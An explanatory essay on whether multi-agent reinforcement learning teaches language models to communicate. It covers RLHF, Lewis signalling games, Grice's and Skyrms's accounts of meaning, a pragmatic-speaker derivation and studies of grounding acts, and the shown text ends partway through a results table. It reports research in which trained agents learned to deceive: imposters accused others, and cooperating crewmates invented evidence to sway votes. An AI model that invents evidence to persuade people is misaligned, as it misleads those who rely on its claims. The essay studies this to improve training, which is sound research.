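# Does reinforcement learning on multi-agent tasks teach language models to communicate?

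## What it means to communicate, and how language models are trained

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People use language models to explain contracts, report faults and answer questions, and models increasingly pass messages to other models. Researchers disagree about whether the models are communicating or only producing the kind of text that people produce when they communicate. Much of the disagreement is about training. Some researchers think a model learns to communicate only when its reward depends on another agent understanding it. Others think the ability comes from the text a model first learns from, and that later training at most brings it out. Some also worry that agents trained together will come to understand only each other.

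### How language models are trained

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the network to assign a higher probability to each token that comes next in the text. At this stage the model has no partner and no task other than prediction.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers use chat-style fine-tuning to make it more reliable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. First, contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and for a chat assistant the examples are dialogues. Contractors then ranked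 alternative replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which reply they would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, shifted the language model towards replies that scored well. The ranking, reward model and reinforcement learning together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

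The procedure worked as its designers intended, and contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. But the reward comes from a judgement about a piece of text, and the person judging need not do anything with the text afterwards. Developers have since changed parts of the procedure. *Instructions are all you need* (2025), for example, trains its reward model without human raters, using about 14,000 automatically labelled examples. The reward still comes from a judgement about the text, in this case whether a reply satisfies a stated constraint.

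In multi-agent reinforcement learning the reward has a different source. Several agents act in one task, each sees only part of it, and the reward depends on what they do together. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formal version. At each step an agent receives its own partial observation and the messages that the others sent one step earlier. It then chooses both an action and a message. In the fully cooperative case every agent receives the same reward $r_t$ at step $t$, and each agent adjusts how it acts and what it sends so as to maximise

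$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \geq 1} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\Big],$$

which is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less ($\gamma$ is a number below 1). Nothing in the sum refers to wording or tone. A message can raise $J$ only by changing what some other agent does. In one of their tasks a speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees a second digit and must name the sum of the two. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the listener is right and nothing otherwise.

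The hope that such training might produce more than a useful code dates back to at least 2017. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017) described agents in a simple two-dimensional world, each of which received the sum of all the agents' rewards. It hypothesized that "true language understanding" would come from learning words together with their effects on the world, rather than from finding patterns in a huge corpus. Those agents started with symbols that had no meaning, and the researchers added English labels for their own convenience. A pretrained language model already knows English, so the question becomes whether being rewarded for a partner's success teaches it to use the language it has.

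A shared reward gives agents an incentive to communicate but doesn't guarantee that they will. Eccles and colleagues point out that agents can get stuck not communicating. If the speaker sends random symbols and the listener ignores them, the listener gains nothing by starting to pay attention, and the speaker gains nothing by starting to send meaningful ones. They report that their agents often failed to use the channel at all. These were small networks learning from scratch, and two models that both read English are much less likely to start out in that position.

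### A failed server

Suppose agent A reads a log showing that server 3 of four has failed. Agent B can restart one server but sees only A's message. B knows that exactly one server is down but has no reason to suspect any particular one. A knows something that B needs but cannot see, which is called information asymmetry.

A might write, "There seems to be a server issue, happy to help." The sentence is true and polite, and it leaves B exactly where it was. B picks a server at random and has a 25% chance of being right. If A writes "restart server 3", B is right every time. Picking one possibility out of four equally likely ones takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information, and the second message supplies both. "It's one of the last two" would supply one bit and bring B to 50%. In general, the information that messages $M$ carry about the state of the world $S$ is

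$$I(S;M) = H(S) - H(S \mid M),$$

the listener's uncertainty before reading minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

If A and B share a reward of 1 for a correct restart, the vague message yields 0.25 on average and the precise one yields 1, so training can favor the precise message. But repeated correct restarts are limited evidence of communication, because B might have found out about the failure some other way, or A might be copying a number from a log without regard for who is reading. Three further observations help distinguish communication from the appearance of it.

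The first is that A's message changes when what B already knows changes. Suppose B's screen shows which server is down but not that server 3 is in the middle of a backup. "Restart server 3" then tells B nothing new about the failure and may do harm. A useful message would be "wait for the backup to finish". Or suppose B knows the machines only by their position in the rack, so "server 3" doesn't tell B which machine to restart. A speaker that writes "restart server 3" in all these cases is reporting the log without considering what B knows. Researchers use the term pragmatic speaker for one that chooses its words by how likely the listener is to recover what is meant. Its listener model is whatever inside the speaker tracks what the listener knows, what the listener doesn't know, and what the listener will do on reading the message.

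For this test, A needs some evidence about B, such as an earlier message from B, so that it has something to adapt to. In the original task, B never knows anything, so A can earn the full reward by following the fixed rule "name the failed server". Training on that task alone gives A no reason to acquire a listener model, even if A scores well.

The second mark is that B does worse when somebody replaces A's message with one that A sent about another, randomly chosen incident. B's success should fall from 100% to 25%. If it stays high, B's success did not depend on the messages.

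Messages can seem informative without affecting the receiver. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games in which the payoffs changed every round and each player could send a free message before acting. The messages came to predict the sender's next action, as if the sender were announcing a plan. But changing a message made almost no difference to what the other player did in about 89% of the games with two actions per player and in nearly all of those with eight. The researchers then trained agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before delivery, so the original messages could not be of use. Those original messages still predicted the senders' actions just as well. This happened because the same internal network layers produced both the action and the message, and the pattern largely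 disappeared when the researchers separated the two. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, concludes that informative signals do not guarantee communication, since the receiver may be ignoring them.

Scrambling is also a better test than deleting the message. Lowe and colleagues warn that deleting part of a neural network's input may make the network fail because the input is then unlike anything in training, even if the deleted part held no useful information. A message from another incident at least resembles those B received in training.

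The third mark is that the message still works with a new B. The server task is an example of a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world, a receiver sees only the sender's signal and must act, and both get the same payoff. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, stresses that the payoffs stay the same if the signals are switched around in the same way for both players. A and B could use "restart server 1" to mean server 3 and still succeed every time. With four servers and four messages, there are 4! = 24 codes that give a perfect score, and only one of them matches English. If A then meets a B that learned one of the 24 at random with another partner, their expected success rate is 25%, no better than with the polite message that carried no information.

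So two agents that trained together can get a perfect score with a private code, a way of using signals that works between them but fails with outsiders. Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs an agent with a partner it did not train with. How much a good result shows depends on the new partner, from another copy of the original partner, which is a very weak test, to a person who has never seen the system, which is a strong one.

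### What "real" communication could be

Someone could accept all of this and still ask whether A means anything by its message. Philosophers have given at least two accounts of what meaning something requires, and the requirements are very different.

The older account is from Paul Grice (1957), whose *Meaning* distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake. Grice argues that the second kind of meaning requires a person to intend an audience to form a belief by recognizing that intention. Intending to produce a belief is not enough. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder intends the detective to form a belief, but he does not tell the detective anything. Having the intention openly is not enough either. If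 I show Mr. X a photograph of his wife with another man, he will draw the same conclusions whatever he thinks I intend, as he would if he found it by accident. If I draw him a picture of the same scene, its effect depends on his seeing that I am trying to inform him and am not just doodling. Grice therefore counts the drawing, but not the photograph, as a case of meaning something.

Grice proposed, roughly, that a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience recognising that intention. The effect may be a belief or an action. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving at the driver, and the wave works because the driver understands what the policeman wants. "Restart server 3" is supposed to work like the wave. For A to mean it in Grice's sense, A must have an aim that concerns B's understanding,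 and the attempt succeeds only if B recognises that aim.

Grice's conditions are demanding, and people do not always seem to meet them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes a railway employee who reads out the departures because the job requires it and does not care whether any passenger believes them. The employee still seems to communicate something. Similarly, a pupil who tells an examiner the date of Waterloo is not trying to give the examiner a new belief. Grice himself denied that talking must involve elaborate conscious planning. These cases cast doubt on his exact conditions, and they make it hard to deny that a language model communicates simply because nobody can find an explicit intention in it. They cast less doubt on the distinction between telling someone something and merely causing them to believe it.

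Functional accounts drop the requirement of intention. For Skyrms, who builds on Lewis, a signal carries information to the extent that it changes the probabilities of states of the world and of the receiver's acts. A signal can carry a lot of information without transmission succeeding. Suppose B reliably restarts server 4 whenever A reports server 3, and makes a similar mistake for every other report. A's reports then carry as much information as they can about both the state of the servers and B's acts, but the failed servers stay down. Transmission succeeds when B does what it would have done had it seen the log itself.

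Skyrms shows that signals can come to carry information and guide action between parties that have no thoughts about each other. In the simplest case, there are two equally likely states of the world, two signals and two acts. The sender has an urn of coloured balls for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state to choose a signal, and the receiver draws one from the urn for that signal to choose an act. After a success, each adds another ball of the colour just drawn to the urn it came from. Skyrms cites a proof that this process ends in perfect signalling with probability one. The proof covers only this case, and Eccles and colleagues had less success with neural networks. Skyrms thinks Grice noticed a real difference, but he takes it to be the one between conventional and non-conventional meaning, and he holds that evolution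 and learning can produce conventions without intentions.

The three marks test communication in the functional sense. Scrambling the message shows whether it guides B's action. Changing what B knows shows whether A's messages supply information that B lacks, since the same words can carry two bits to one listener and none to another. Trying a new B goes slightly beyond what Skyrms requires, because a private code counts as a signalling system for the two agents that share it. But this test measures the same kind of success over a larger group.

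These three marks bear on Grice's sense only indirectly. Suppose A forwards the line from the log instead of writing a message. B gets its two bits, B fails if the line is scrambled, and any new B that can read logs will succeed. If A forwards the line only when B has not already seen it, A's behaviour also depends on what B knows. All three marks are then present, but as with Grice's photograph, B would have drawn the same conclusion if the line had turned up by accident. Conversely, A might mean every word in Grice's sense but have a partner that ignores its messages, in which case scrambling them would change nothing.

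Adaptation to the listener is probably the most useful of the three for Grice's question. A speaker that intends to be understood needs to estimate what its listener can understand, so it should adjust what it says when the listener changes. But a list of learned rules ("if B has a screen, leave out the server number") can produce the same adjustments. That explanation becomes less plausible as the changes in what B knows become more varied and less like anything A encountered in training.

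## The view that having to inform a partner teaches communication

People who expect partner training to teach communication can put their case in four steps.

1. The speaker knows something that the listener needs and cannot see.
2. The speaker's reward depends on what the listener does after reading the message.
3. One message therefore earns more than another only if it makes the right act more likely, and the obvious way to do that is to supply what the listener lacks.
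4. Listeners lack different things. A speaker that meets many of them, and has some evidence about each, earns most if it works out what the present listener lacks.

The failed server example illustrates the first three steps. "Restart server 3" earns four times as much reward as the polite message because B can act on it. The fourth step makes the view interesting because it would produce a listener model, but it is also the weakest step. It assumes that a network will learn whatever would earn the most reward, and a network may learn something simpler instead.

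### From invented signals to English

Lewis's signalling games contain the first two steps, but Lewis was explaining conventions and had no training method in mind. OpenAI's 2017 project put agents in a similar position and used reinforcement learning to develop the signals. An agent's goal might be to look at a landmark, to go there, or to get another agent to go there. Senders had more help than trial and error usually gives, because the training procedure could calculate how a slightly different message would have changed the reward and adjusted the sender accordingly.

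The agents came to use separate symbols for landmarks, actions and other agents, but the researchers had to adjust the training considerably to get this result. Some agents used a single symbol with varying gaps, much like Morse code. With a large vocabulary, agents coined one symbol for an entire instruction such as "red agent, go to blue landmark". Others identified landmarks by their position on the map instead of their colour. These codes worked for the agents, but the researchers wanted symbols that combine and that people can read. So they penalised each utterance slightly, rewarded the reuse of popular words, and removed the shared map coordinates. The need to inform a partner was enough to produce informative signals, but much of their resemblance to a language came from the extra incentives.

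The same project exposed a gap in the second step. When agents could not send messages, they pointed, led each other to targets and, in extreme cases, pushed an agent that could not see to its goal. Pushing the agent earns the same reward as telling it where to go, much as Grice's policeman can stop a car by standing in front of it. Rewarding what the listener does therefore rewards communication only if the speaker has no other way to make it happen.

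OpenAI planned to link the invented languages to English by having its agents communicate with agents that already spoke English. Pretrained language models make that much easier, and several groups have now applied the argument to these models.

*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) proposes teaching models to say when they are unsure through "social supervision", in which the training signal comes from how well a group of agents works together and not from labels on each reply. Labelling replies is difficult because whether a model should be unsure depends on what that particular model knows. A training example in which the assistant hedges about where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from is right for a model that doesn't know and wrong for one that does. In the proposed setup, an asker without tools puts a question to two helpers, one that can search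 Wikipedia and one that can search PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. Each helper decides whether to search and whether to mark its reply as an answer or a hedge. The group's score is based on the accuracy of the final answer, minus a small penalty for each search.

Rewards like this are noisy. The vague message about the servers still succeeds one time in four, so a method that imitates successful conversations will imitate some vague ones. Eisenstein and colleagues, who train by imitating high-scoring conversations, address this by grouping the conversations about a question by their sequence of moves (ask, search, answer, hedge) and averaging the reward within each group. They then pick a conversation to imitate from the group with the best average.

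Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tie the reward more closely to what listeners believe. Their agents play a text version of the game Among Us, in which four crewmates try to identify an imposter who is killing them off. Winning is a poor guide to whether a given message helped, since a crewmate can identify the imposter correctly and still be outvoted. So between messages the game asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. The speaker's reward is the change in

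$$B_t = \sum_{k} \pi^k(q \mid \tau^k_t),$$

where $q$ is the real imposter and $\pi^k(q \mid \tau^k_t)$ is the probability that crewmate $k$ gives to $q$ after everything $k$ has seen and heard. If a message moves three crewmates from 1/3 to 2/3, its sender earns 1. The crewmates also learn to listen, through separate training in predicting who the imposter is. Both this group and Eisenstein's report gains over the models they started with.

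Other researchers use the same framing. In *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Stengel-Eskin casts three skills as speaker-listener games: expressing calibrated confidence, responding sensibly to good and bad persuasion, and reporting one's reasoning faithfully. The games often run on smaller models and are used to train larger ones. Liu, Liang and colleagues note in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that developers pretrain most language models independently and do not optimise them for coordination. Because existing fine-tuning relies on individual rewards that must be designed for each agent, the researchers treat collaboration as a cooperative multi-agent problem.

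Investors have funded a related idea. Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood* reported in January 2026 that the startup humans& had raised $480 million, at a valuation of $4.48 billion, for AI that helps people work together. Co-founder Eric Zelikman said that the current paradigm of questioning and answering "is not going to get us there". His remark is weak evidence for the argument, because the company hopes to sell the alternative and the remark concerns products more than training methods.

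### The best speaker under a reward for being understood

The third step has an exact version. Let $s$ be what the speaker has to convey and $u$ the message it chooses. $L(s \mid u)$ is the probability that the listener recovers $s$ from $u$, and for now the listener is fixed and does not learn. Suppose the speaker's reward is $\log L(s \mid u)$. This is 0 when the listener is certain to get it right, and it falls without limit as the listener's chance approaches zero. To keep the speaker close to ordinary English, add the penalty that a popular version of RLHF uses, which grows as the speaker $\pi$ departs from the original model $\pi_0$. The speaker then maximises

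$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi}\big[\log L(s \mid u)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(u \mid s)/\pi_0(u \mid s)\big)$ over the messages that the new speaker sends. It is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets how much a departure costs. Putting both terms under one sum gives

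$$-\beta \sum_u \pi(u \mid s) \, \log \frac{\pi(u \mid s)}{\pi_0(u \mid s)\, L(s \mid u)^{1/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over messages, but it does not add up to 1. Call its total $Z(s)$ and divide by it to get

$$\pi^*(u \mid s) = \frac{\pi_0(u \mid s)\, L(s \mid u)^{1/\beta}}{Z(s)}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The speaker cannot affect the first term. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best speaker chooses each message with probability proportional to the original model's probability for it times the listener's chance of understanding it raised to the power $1/\beta$.

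Cognitive scientists know this formula from another source. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed the rational speech act model in 2012 to predict how people choose and interpret words in reference games. It starts from a literal listener, who picks at random among the items that a word fits. The speaker chooses words with probability

$$S(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big),$$

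where $C(u)$ is the effort a word takes and $\alpha$ is how reliably the speaker goes for the best option. Setting $\alpha = 1/\beta$ and $C(u) = -\beta \log \pi_0(u \mid s)$ turns this into $\pi^*$. A phrase that the original model would rarely produce has the same role as a phrase that takes a person effort to say. The best speaker under this reward is therefore a pragmatic speaker, although the reward contains no rule about pragmatics.

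### The blue circle

Suppose a speaker has one word to get a listener to pick the blue circle from a set that also contains a blue square and a green square. The original model produces "blue" and "circle" equally often. A literal listener always picks correctly after hearing "circle", but only half the time after hearing "blue", because two of the objects are blue.

At $\beta = 1$, "circle" has a weight of $\tfrac12 \times 1$ and "blue" has a weight of $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$, so the probability of "circle" rises from 1/2 to 2/3. At $\beta = 0.25$, the exponent is 4, so the weight of "blue" falls to $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac1{16}$ and the probability of "circle" rises to 16/17, or about 94%.

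Now suppose the reward comes from a rater who scores "blue" 0.5 higher because it reads better. The best response multiplies the odds of "blue" by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, this raises the probability of "blue" to about 62%.

| Reward | Speaker says "circle" | Listener picks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50% | 75% |
| Being understood, β = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Being understood, β = 0.25 | 94% | 97% |
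| Style bonus for "blue", β = 1 | 38% | 69% |
| Style bonus for "blue", β = 0.25 | 12% | 56% |

The style bonus does harm here, but it could just as easily have helped. If a green circle replaces the blue square, "blue" becomes the word that singles out the target. The reward for being understood now raises the speaker's use of "blue" to 2/3 and then to 94%. The rater's style bonus still raises it to 62%, as before, because the bonus ignores the other objects in the set. If the two sets come up equally often, a speaker trained on the style bonus averages 75% success however long it trains, the same as before training.

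A more careful rater, who looked at the set and scored "circle" higher because it was clearer, would give much the same reward as the listener. Both rewards would depend on the listener's chance of recovering the target, which is what matters.

The fourth step appears when listeners differ. Suppose the target is the green square in the original set, and the original model says "green" or "square" equally often. For a listener who sees colour, "green" identifies the target and "square" leaves two candidates. For a listener whose screen shows only shades of grey, "square" still leaves two, but "green" leaves all three. At $\beta = 0.25$, the best speaker says "green" to the first listener about 94% of the time and "square" to the second about 84% of the time. As in the server task, the speaker needs some sign of which listener it is addressing, and training only with listeners who see colour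 would give it no reason to track such signs.

The logarithm in the reward is an idealisation. Most tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a message's average reward is $L(s \mid u)$, and the best speaker chooses $u$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(u \mid s)\exp(L(s \mid u)/\beta)$. In the original set, the probability of "circle" then rises to 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 0.25$. This reward still favours "circle", but less strongly than the logarithmic one, because failure lowers it by at most 1. Developers may also want to add a style score to the success score. In this example, the rater's half point for "blue" would exactly cancel the success reward's preference for "circle", and the model would continue to choose between the two words at random.

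### The same formula describes RLHF

So far the argument seems to set partner training apart from chat-style fine-tuning. Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, complicates this by showing that RLHF has the same mathematical form. A pragmatic speaker with unlimited computing power could run every possible message past a perfect copy of the listener. Real speakers can't, so Nguyen describes a bounded version with two parts, a base speaker that proposes plausible messages and a model of the listener that selects among them:

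$$S(u \mid s) \propto S_{\text{base}}(u \mid s)\; L_{\text{model}}(s \mid u).$$

In RLHF, the pretrained model $\pi_0$ is the base speaker. If $R(u)$ is the reward model's score for a text $u$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0(u)\exp(R(u)/\beta)$, so $\exp(R(u)/\beta)$ corresponds to the listener term. On this reading, RLHF also trains a pragmatic speaker, but its listener is a prediction of how a person would rate the text.

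Nguyen thinks a reward model makes a poor listener for two reasons. First, it estimates the chance that a message gets the intended point across, but not what else a reader might take the message to mean. A speaker that learns its summary would get 6 out of 10 cannot tell from the score whether to make it shorter or more faithful. Second, a reward model predicts somebody's immediate judgement and has no information about what happens afterwards, so it could give a high score to a recipe that reads well but makes people ill.

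Partner training does better on the second point, since the reward comes only after the listener has acted. It also has an advantage on the first point, but may well not use it. A listener who picks the blue square has revealed how it misunderstood "blue". But if the speaker is trained only on the resulting score of 0, it learns that it failed but not how, much like the writer who got 6 out of 10. Nguyen suggests more structured feedback, such as a description in words of what the message conveyed. That would also be possible without a partner who shares the reward.

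This weakens the strong version of the view, that only a reward from a partner's understanding can teach communication. A good enough model of readers, used as the reward model, could also teach it. A practical version still seems fair from my reading of the mathematics: a listener that must act is a more direct source of the right reward than a prediction of what a rater will like.

### What the formula leaves open

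The formula describes how the best speaker behaves, not how a network produces that behaviour. In Nguyen's framework, any language model counts as a bounded pragmatic speaker if the same model fills both places in the formula, because squaring its probabilities does not change which message is most probable. Even a model that has never had a listener meets this definition, so meeting it is not evidence that a network contains a model of a listener.

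Nguyen compares reinforcement learning to storing the results of slow thinking for quick use. It is slow to work out, for each new set of items, which ones a word fits and how a listener would choose among them. A trained network can skip that work and give a stored answer, and in the situations it trained on, its messages would not reveal that it had done so. For example, a speaker that has memorised "circle" for one picture and "blue" for another gets the full reward on both.

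The original model also limits what training can achieve. Suppose it produces "circle" 1% of the time instead of 50%. The best speaker then produces it only about 2% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and about 14% of the time even at $\beta = 0.25$. If the original model never produces "circle", neither does the best speaker, whatever the listener needs. Nguyen describes a test that helps distinguish a model that can't produce the right message from one that can but doesn't choose it. A person ranks several candidate messages from the model, and the test measures how much success improves. A large improvement means that the model's problem is choosing the message, which a reward for being understood could correct.

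Another assumption is that the listener is fixed and understands English. The speaker adapts to $L$, whatever it is. If the listener takes "circle" to mean a square and "square" to mean a circle, the best speaker will learn to say "square" when it means a circle. The penalty for moving away from the original model only partly prevents this, and Sarkar and colleagues found that their agents drifted into random tokens when they set the penalty too low. If the listener also learns, $L$ changes too, and the two can settle on a code of their own.

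Even a fixed listener with good English, such as a chat model, may be a poor stand-in for a person. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, a researcher's blog post, argues for training with simulated people because a model needs to learn things like which explanation would clear up a student's misconception. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a 2026 study of experiments with about 208,000 participants, in which pretrained models predicted people's answers better than the chat and reasoning models built from them. The gap grew from one generation of models to the next.

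In the blue circle example, suppose that a simulated listener correctly guesses the blue circle from "blue" 90% of the time, perhaps because it has picked up the speaker's habits, while people do so only 50% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, training with the simulated listener raises the probability that the speaker says "circle" from 50% to only 53%. The speaker is then close to the best it can do for that listener, but it still says "blue" 47% of the time, which leaves people guessing. Using a pretrained model as the listener might help, though the study measured predictions in psychology experiments, not the understanding of messages.

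### Being understood and being honest

In the blue-circle game, honesty needs no separate reward. The speaker is rewarded when the listener picks the true target, and a false description would send the listener to the wrong item. The speaker has this incentive to be honest because it benefits when the listener reaches the truth and because its message is about what the listener has to work out.

Without the first, the same mathematics trains a speaker to deceive. In the formula, $s$ is whatever the speaker is rewarded for conveying. If the speaker is rewarded when the listener picks the green square, the best word is "green", even though the right item is the blue circle. Sarkar and colleagues deliberately give their imposters the crewmates' speaking reward with its sign reversed. The imposters learned to copy the way crewmates talk and to accuse somebody else, and crewmates who had not seen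 the murder sometimes believed them. To do this well, an imposter must anticipate its listeners at least as much as an honest crewmate does.

The crewmates' own behaviour is a bigger problem for the view, because they share the goal of finding the imposter. They often made up evidence and said whatever would convince the others to vote for the right player. Their reward depends only on how strongly the listeners believe that the real imposter is guilty. A crewmate that correctly suspects Green but has no evidence therefore gets a higher reward by falsely saying "I saw Green leave the room".

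Shared interests do not guarantee useful expressions of doubt either. Eisenstein and colleagues analyse a simplified game with two helpers, each of whom either searches and answers confidently or guesses and hedges. Both earn 1 if the final answer is right, and the asker prefers a confident answer to a hedge. Suppose that guesses are right 30% of the time and searching reduces the searcher's payoff by 0.05. If one helper's search gives the right answer 90% of the time and the other's 40%, the only stable outcome is for the helper with the more accurate search to use it and the other to guess and hedge, so the asker can identify the better source by its confidence.

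If the figures are 85% and 80%, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the helper with the slightly worse tool searches, and the better-equipped helper guesses and hedges because the other is already searching. A model trained on that outcome would learn to hedge on questions it could have looked up. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the tools should be very effective on some questions and complement each other, so that it is clear which helper should search. They chose biomedical questions and questions about entities of varying popularity partly for this reason, since a model is less likely to know the obscure answers without searching.

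Choosing the task well does not stop the speaker from inventing evidence. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and name truthfulness as a goal for later work. Training for truthfulness would require a separate reward for claims that match what the speaker has seen, because $\log L(s \mid u)$ is the same for a true message and a false one that convinces the listener equally well.

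## The view that chat training rewards text that looks communicative

People who expect partner training to work usually also hold that chat-style fine-tuning rewards the features people use to recognise a helpful reply, such as a confident tone, a tidy layout and an offer of more help. A model could learn all of these without keeping track of what its reader knows. The claim about chat-style fine-tuning could be true even if partner training also fails, so it needs its own evidence.

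### A rater who doesn't have to use the reply

Neither the contractor who ranks two replies about the failed server nor the reward model acts on them, whereas B would find out which reply was right by acting on it. This difference hardly matters in easy cases, since anyone can see that "restart server 3" is more useful than an offer of help, but it matters when the better and worse replies look alike. If one reply names server 3, the other names server 2, and the contractor has no log, the contractor has to rank them by something else, such as the wording.

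In a 2024 comment quoted on Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy contrasted the reward for winning a game with the reward model, which he called "just a vibe check". Developers have since trained models on many tasks with checkable answers, but it is much harder to check whether a reader has understood an explanation.

A second problem arises when raters judge one turn at a time. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and the model's best guess is right with probability $p$. If the model guesses, the user gets what they wanted with probability $p$. If it asks first, the user gets it for certain but pays a cost $c$ for the extra exchange. Over the whole conversation, asking is better whenever

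$$1 - c > p.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, asking is worth 0.9 and guessing 0.5. But a rater who scores only how well the next reply answers the request gives a question no credit, so guessing scores higher however small $c$ is. Answering both versions of the request at length scores higher still, because it satisfies the rater either way, but the user then has to find the relevant half. Raters can give credit for good questions if their instructions tell them to.

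### A grader that has read too much

Developers also use language models as graders. A grader may receive the whole transcript of an agent's work, including every command, file and intermediate note, but the person who reads the agent's report usually hasn't seen any of that.

The formula for the best speaker weights each message by $L(s \mid u)^{1/\beta}$. The listener's chance of recovering $s$ also depends on $c$, everything else it has read, so the weight becomes $L(s \mid u, c)^{1/\beta}$. If $c$ is the full transcript, it already contains $s$, and $L(s \mid u, c) = 1$ for every message, even an empty one. All messages then get the same weight, so the best speaker is the original model. Training with such a listener does not reward the speaker for being clear, however long the training lasts.

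Suppose an agent has worked on the failed server for an hour and has started calling server 3 "the backup-blocked node" in its notes. Before training, its final report is equally likely to use either name. A grader with the transcript understands both, so training with that grader leaves the proportions at 50% each. A grader with only the report would have to guess which of four servers the coined name meant, so training with that grader would raise the use of "server 3" to 80% at $\beta = 1$ and to over 99% at $\beta = 0.25$. If the grader with the transcript even slightly prefers compact prose, training will favour the coined name.

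This could explain the common complaint that coding agents' reports use names the agents made up along the way and correct mistakes in drafts the reader never saw. It is only a hypothesis, and there are other possible explanations. An agent has no reliable way of knowing how closely a person has followed its work, and it may have learned to write for other agents. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with the same grader, showing the grader the transcript for one copy and only the report for the other, and then ask people who know nothing about the task to act on the reports.

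### The questions that models don't ask

People in conversation regularly check that they understand each other. Linguists call these checks "grounding acts" and the resulting shared knowledge "common ground". A speaker that tracked what it didn't know about its listener would have a reason to ask questions, so a lack of questions is some evidence that the speaker doesn't model its listener.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three such acts. A clarification clears up something the other person said, as when a student describes being the leader of the class and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up asks for more about something already understood. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", counts only if the message does nothing else. You can tell the two kinds of question apart by putting "O.K." in front, which sounds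 natural before a follow-up and odd before a clarification.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade somebody to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both sets of messages, after the researchers had checked its labels against their own. Each cell below gives the share of GPT-3.5's messages that contained the act, followed by the share for people.

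| Conversations | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 10.8% / 27.9% | 1.1% / 12.9% | 0% / 3.1% |
| English lessons | 11.6% / 12.0% | 5.7% / 16.6% | 0.6% / 3.8% |
| Persuasion | 1.7% / 8.2% | 1.8% / 6.1% | 0% / 0.3% |

The headline result is that the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act, though a plain average of the nine gaps in the table is about 73%. The gap varies a lot, and in English lessons the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did.

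It often asked them at different moments, though. The researchers measured this with Cohen's κ,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two speakers agree on whether to use an act and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. In the emotional support conversations, given the rates above, GPT-3.5 and the human supporters would agree about follow-ups 67% of the time by chance. Their κ of 0.12 corresponds to agreement of about 71%. Across the three collections κ averaged 0.11 for follow-ups and almost exactly zero for clarifications. People don't agree perfectly about when to ask either. When the researchers had pairs of therapists and counsellors continue the same 50 support conversations, κ was 0.36 for follow-ups and 0.48 for clarifications, though the second figure rests on only four clarifications.

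### How much of the gap comes from chat training

These comparisons show a gap but don't show that chat training caused it. To investigate the cause, Shaikh and colleagues used the emotional support conversations to examine open models at different stages of training. One set consisted of versions of Llama 7B trained on several collections of human feedback. Some had only supervised fine-tuning, while others also had preference training with either PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, or DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The figures in brackets are κ.

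| Speaker | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.30) | 3.1% (0.48) |
| Llama 7B, pretrained only | 15.6% (0.18) | 15.3% (0.23) | 3.0% (0.14) |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
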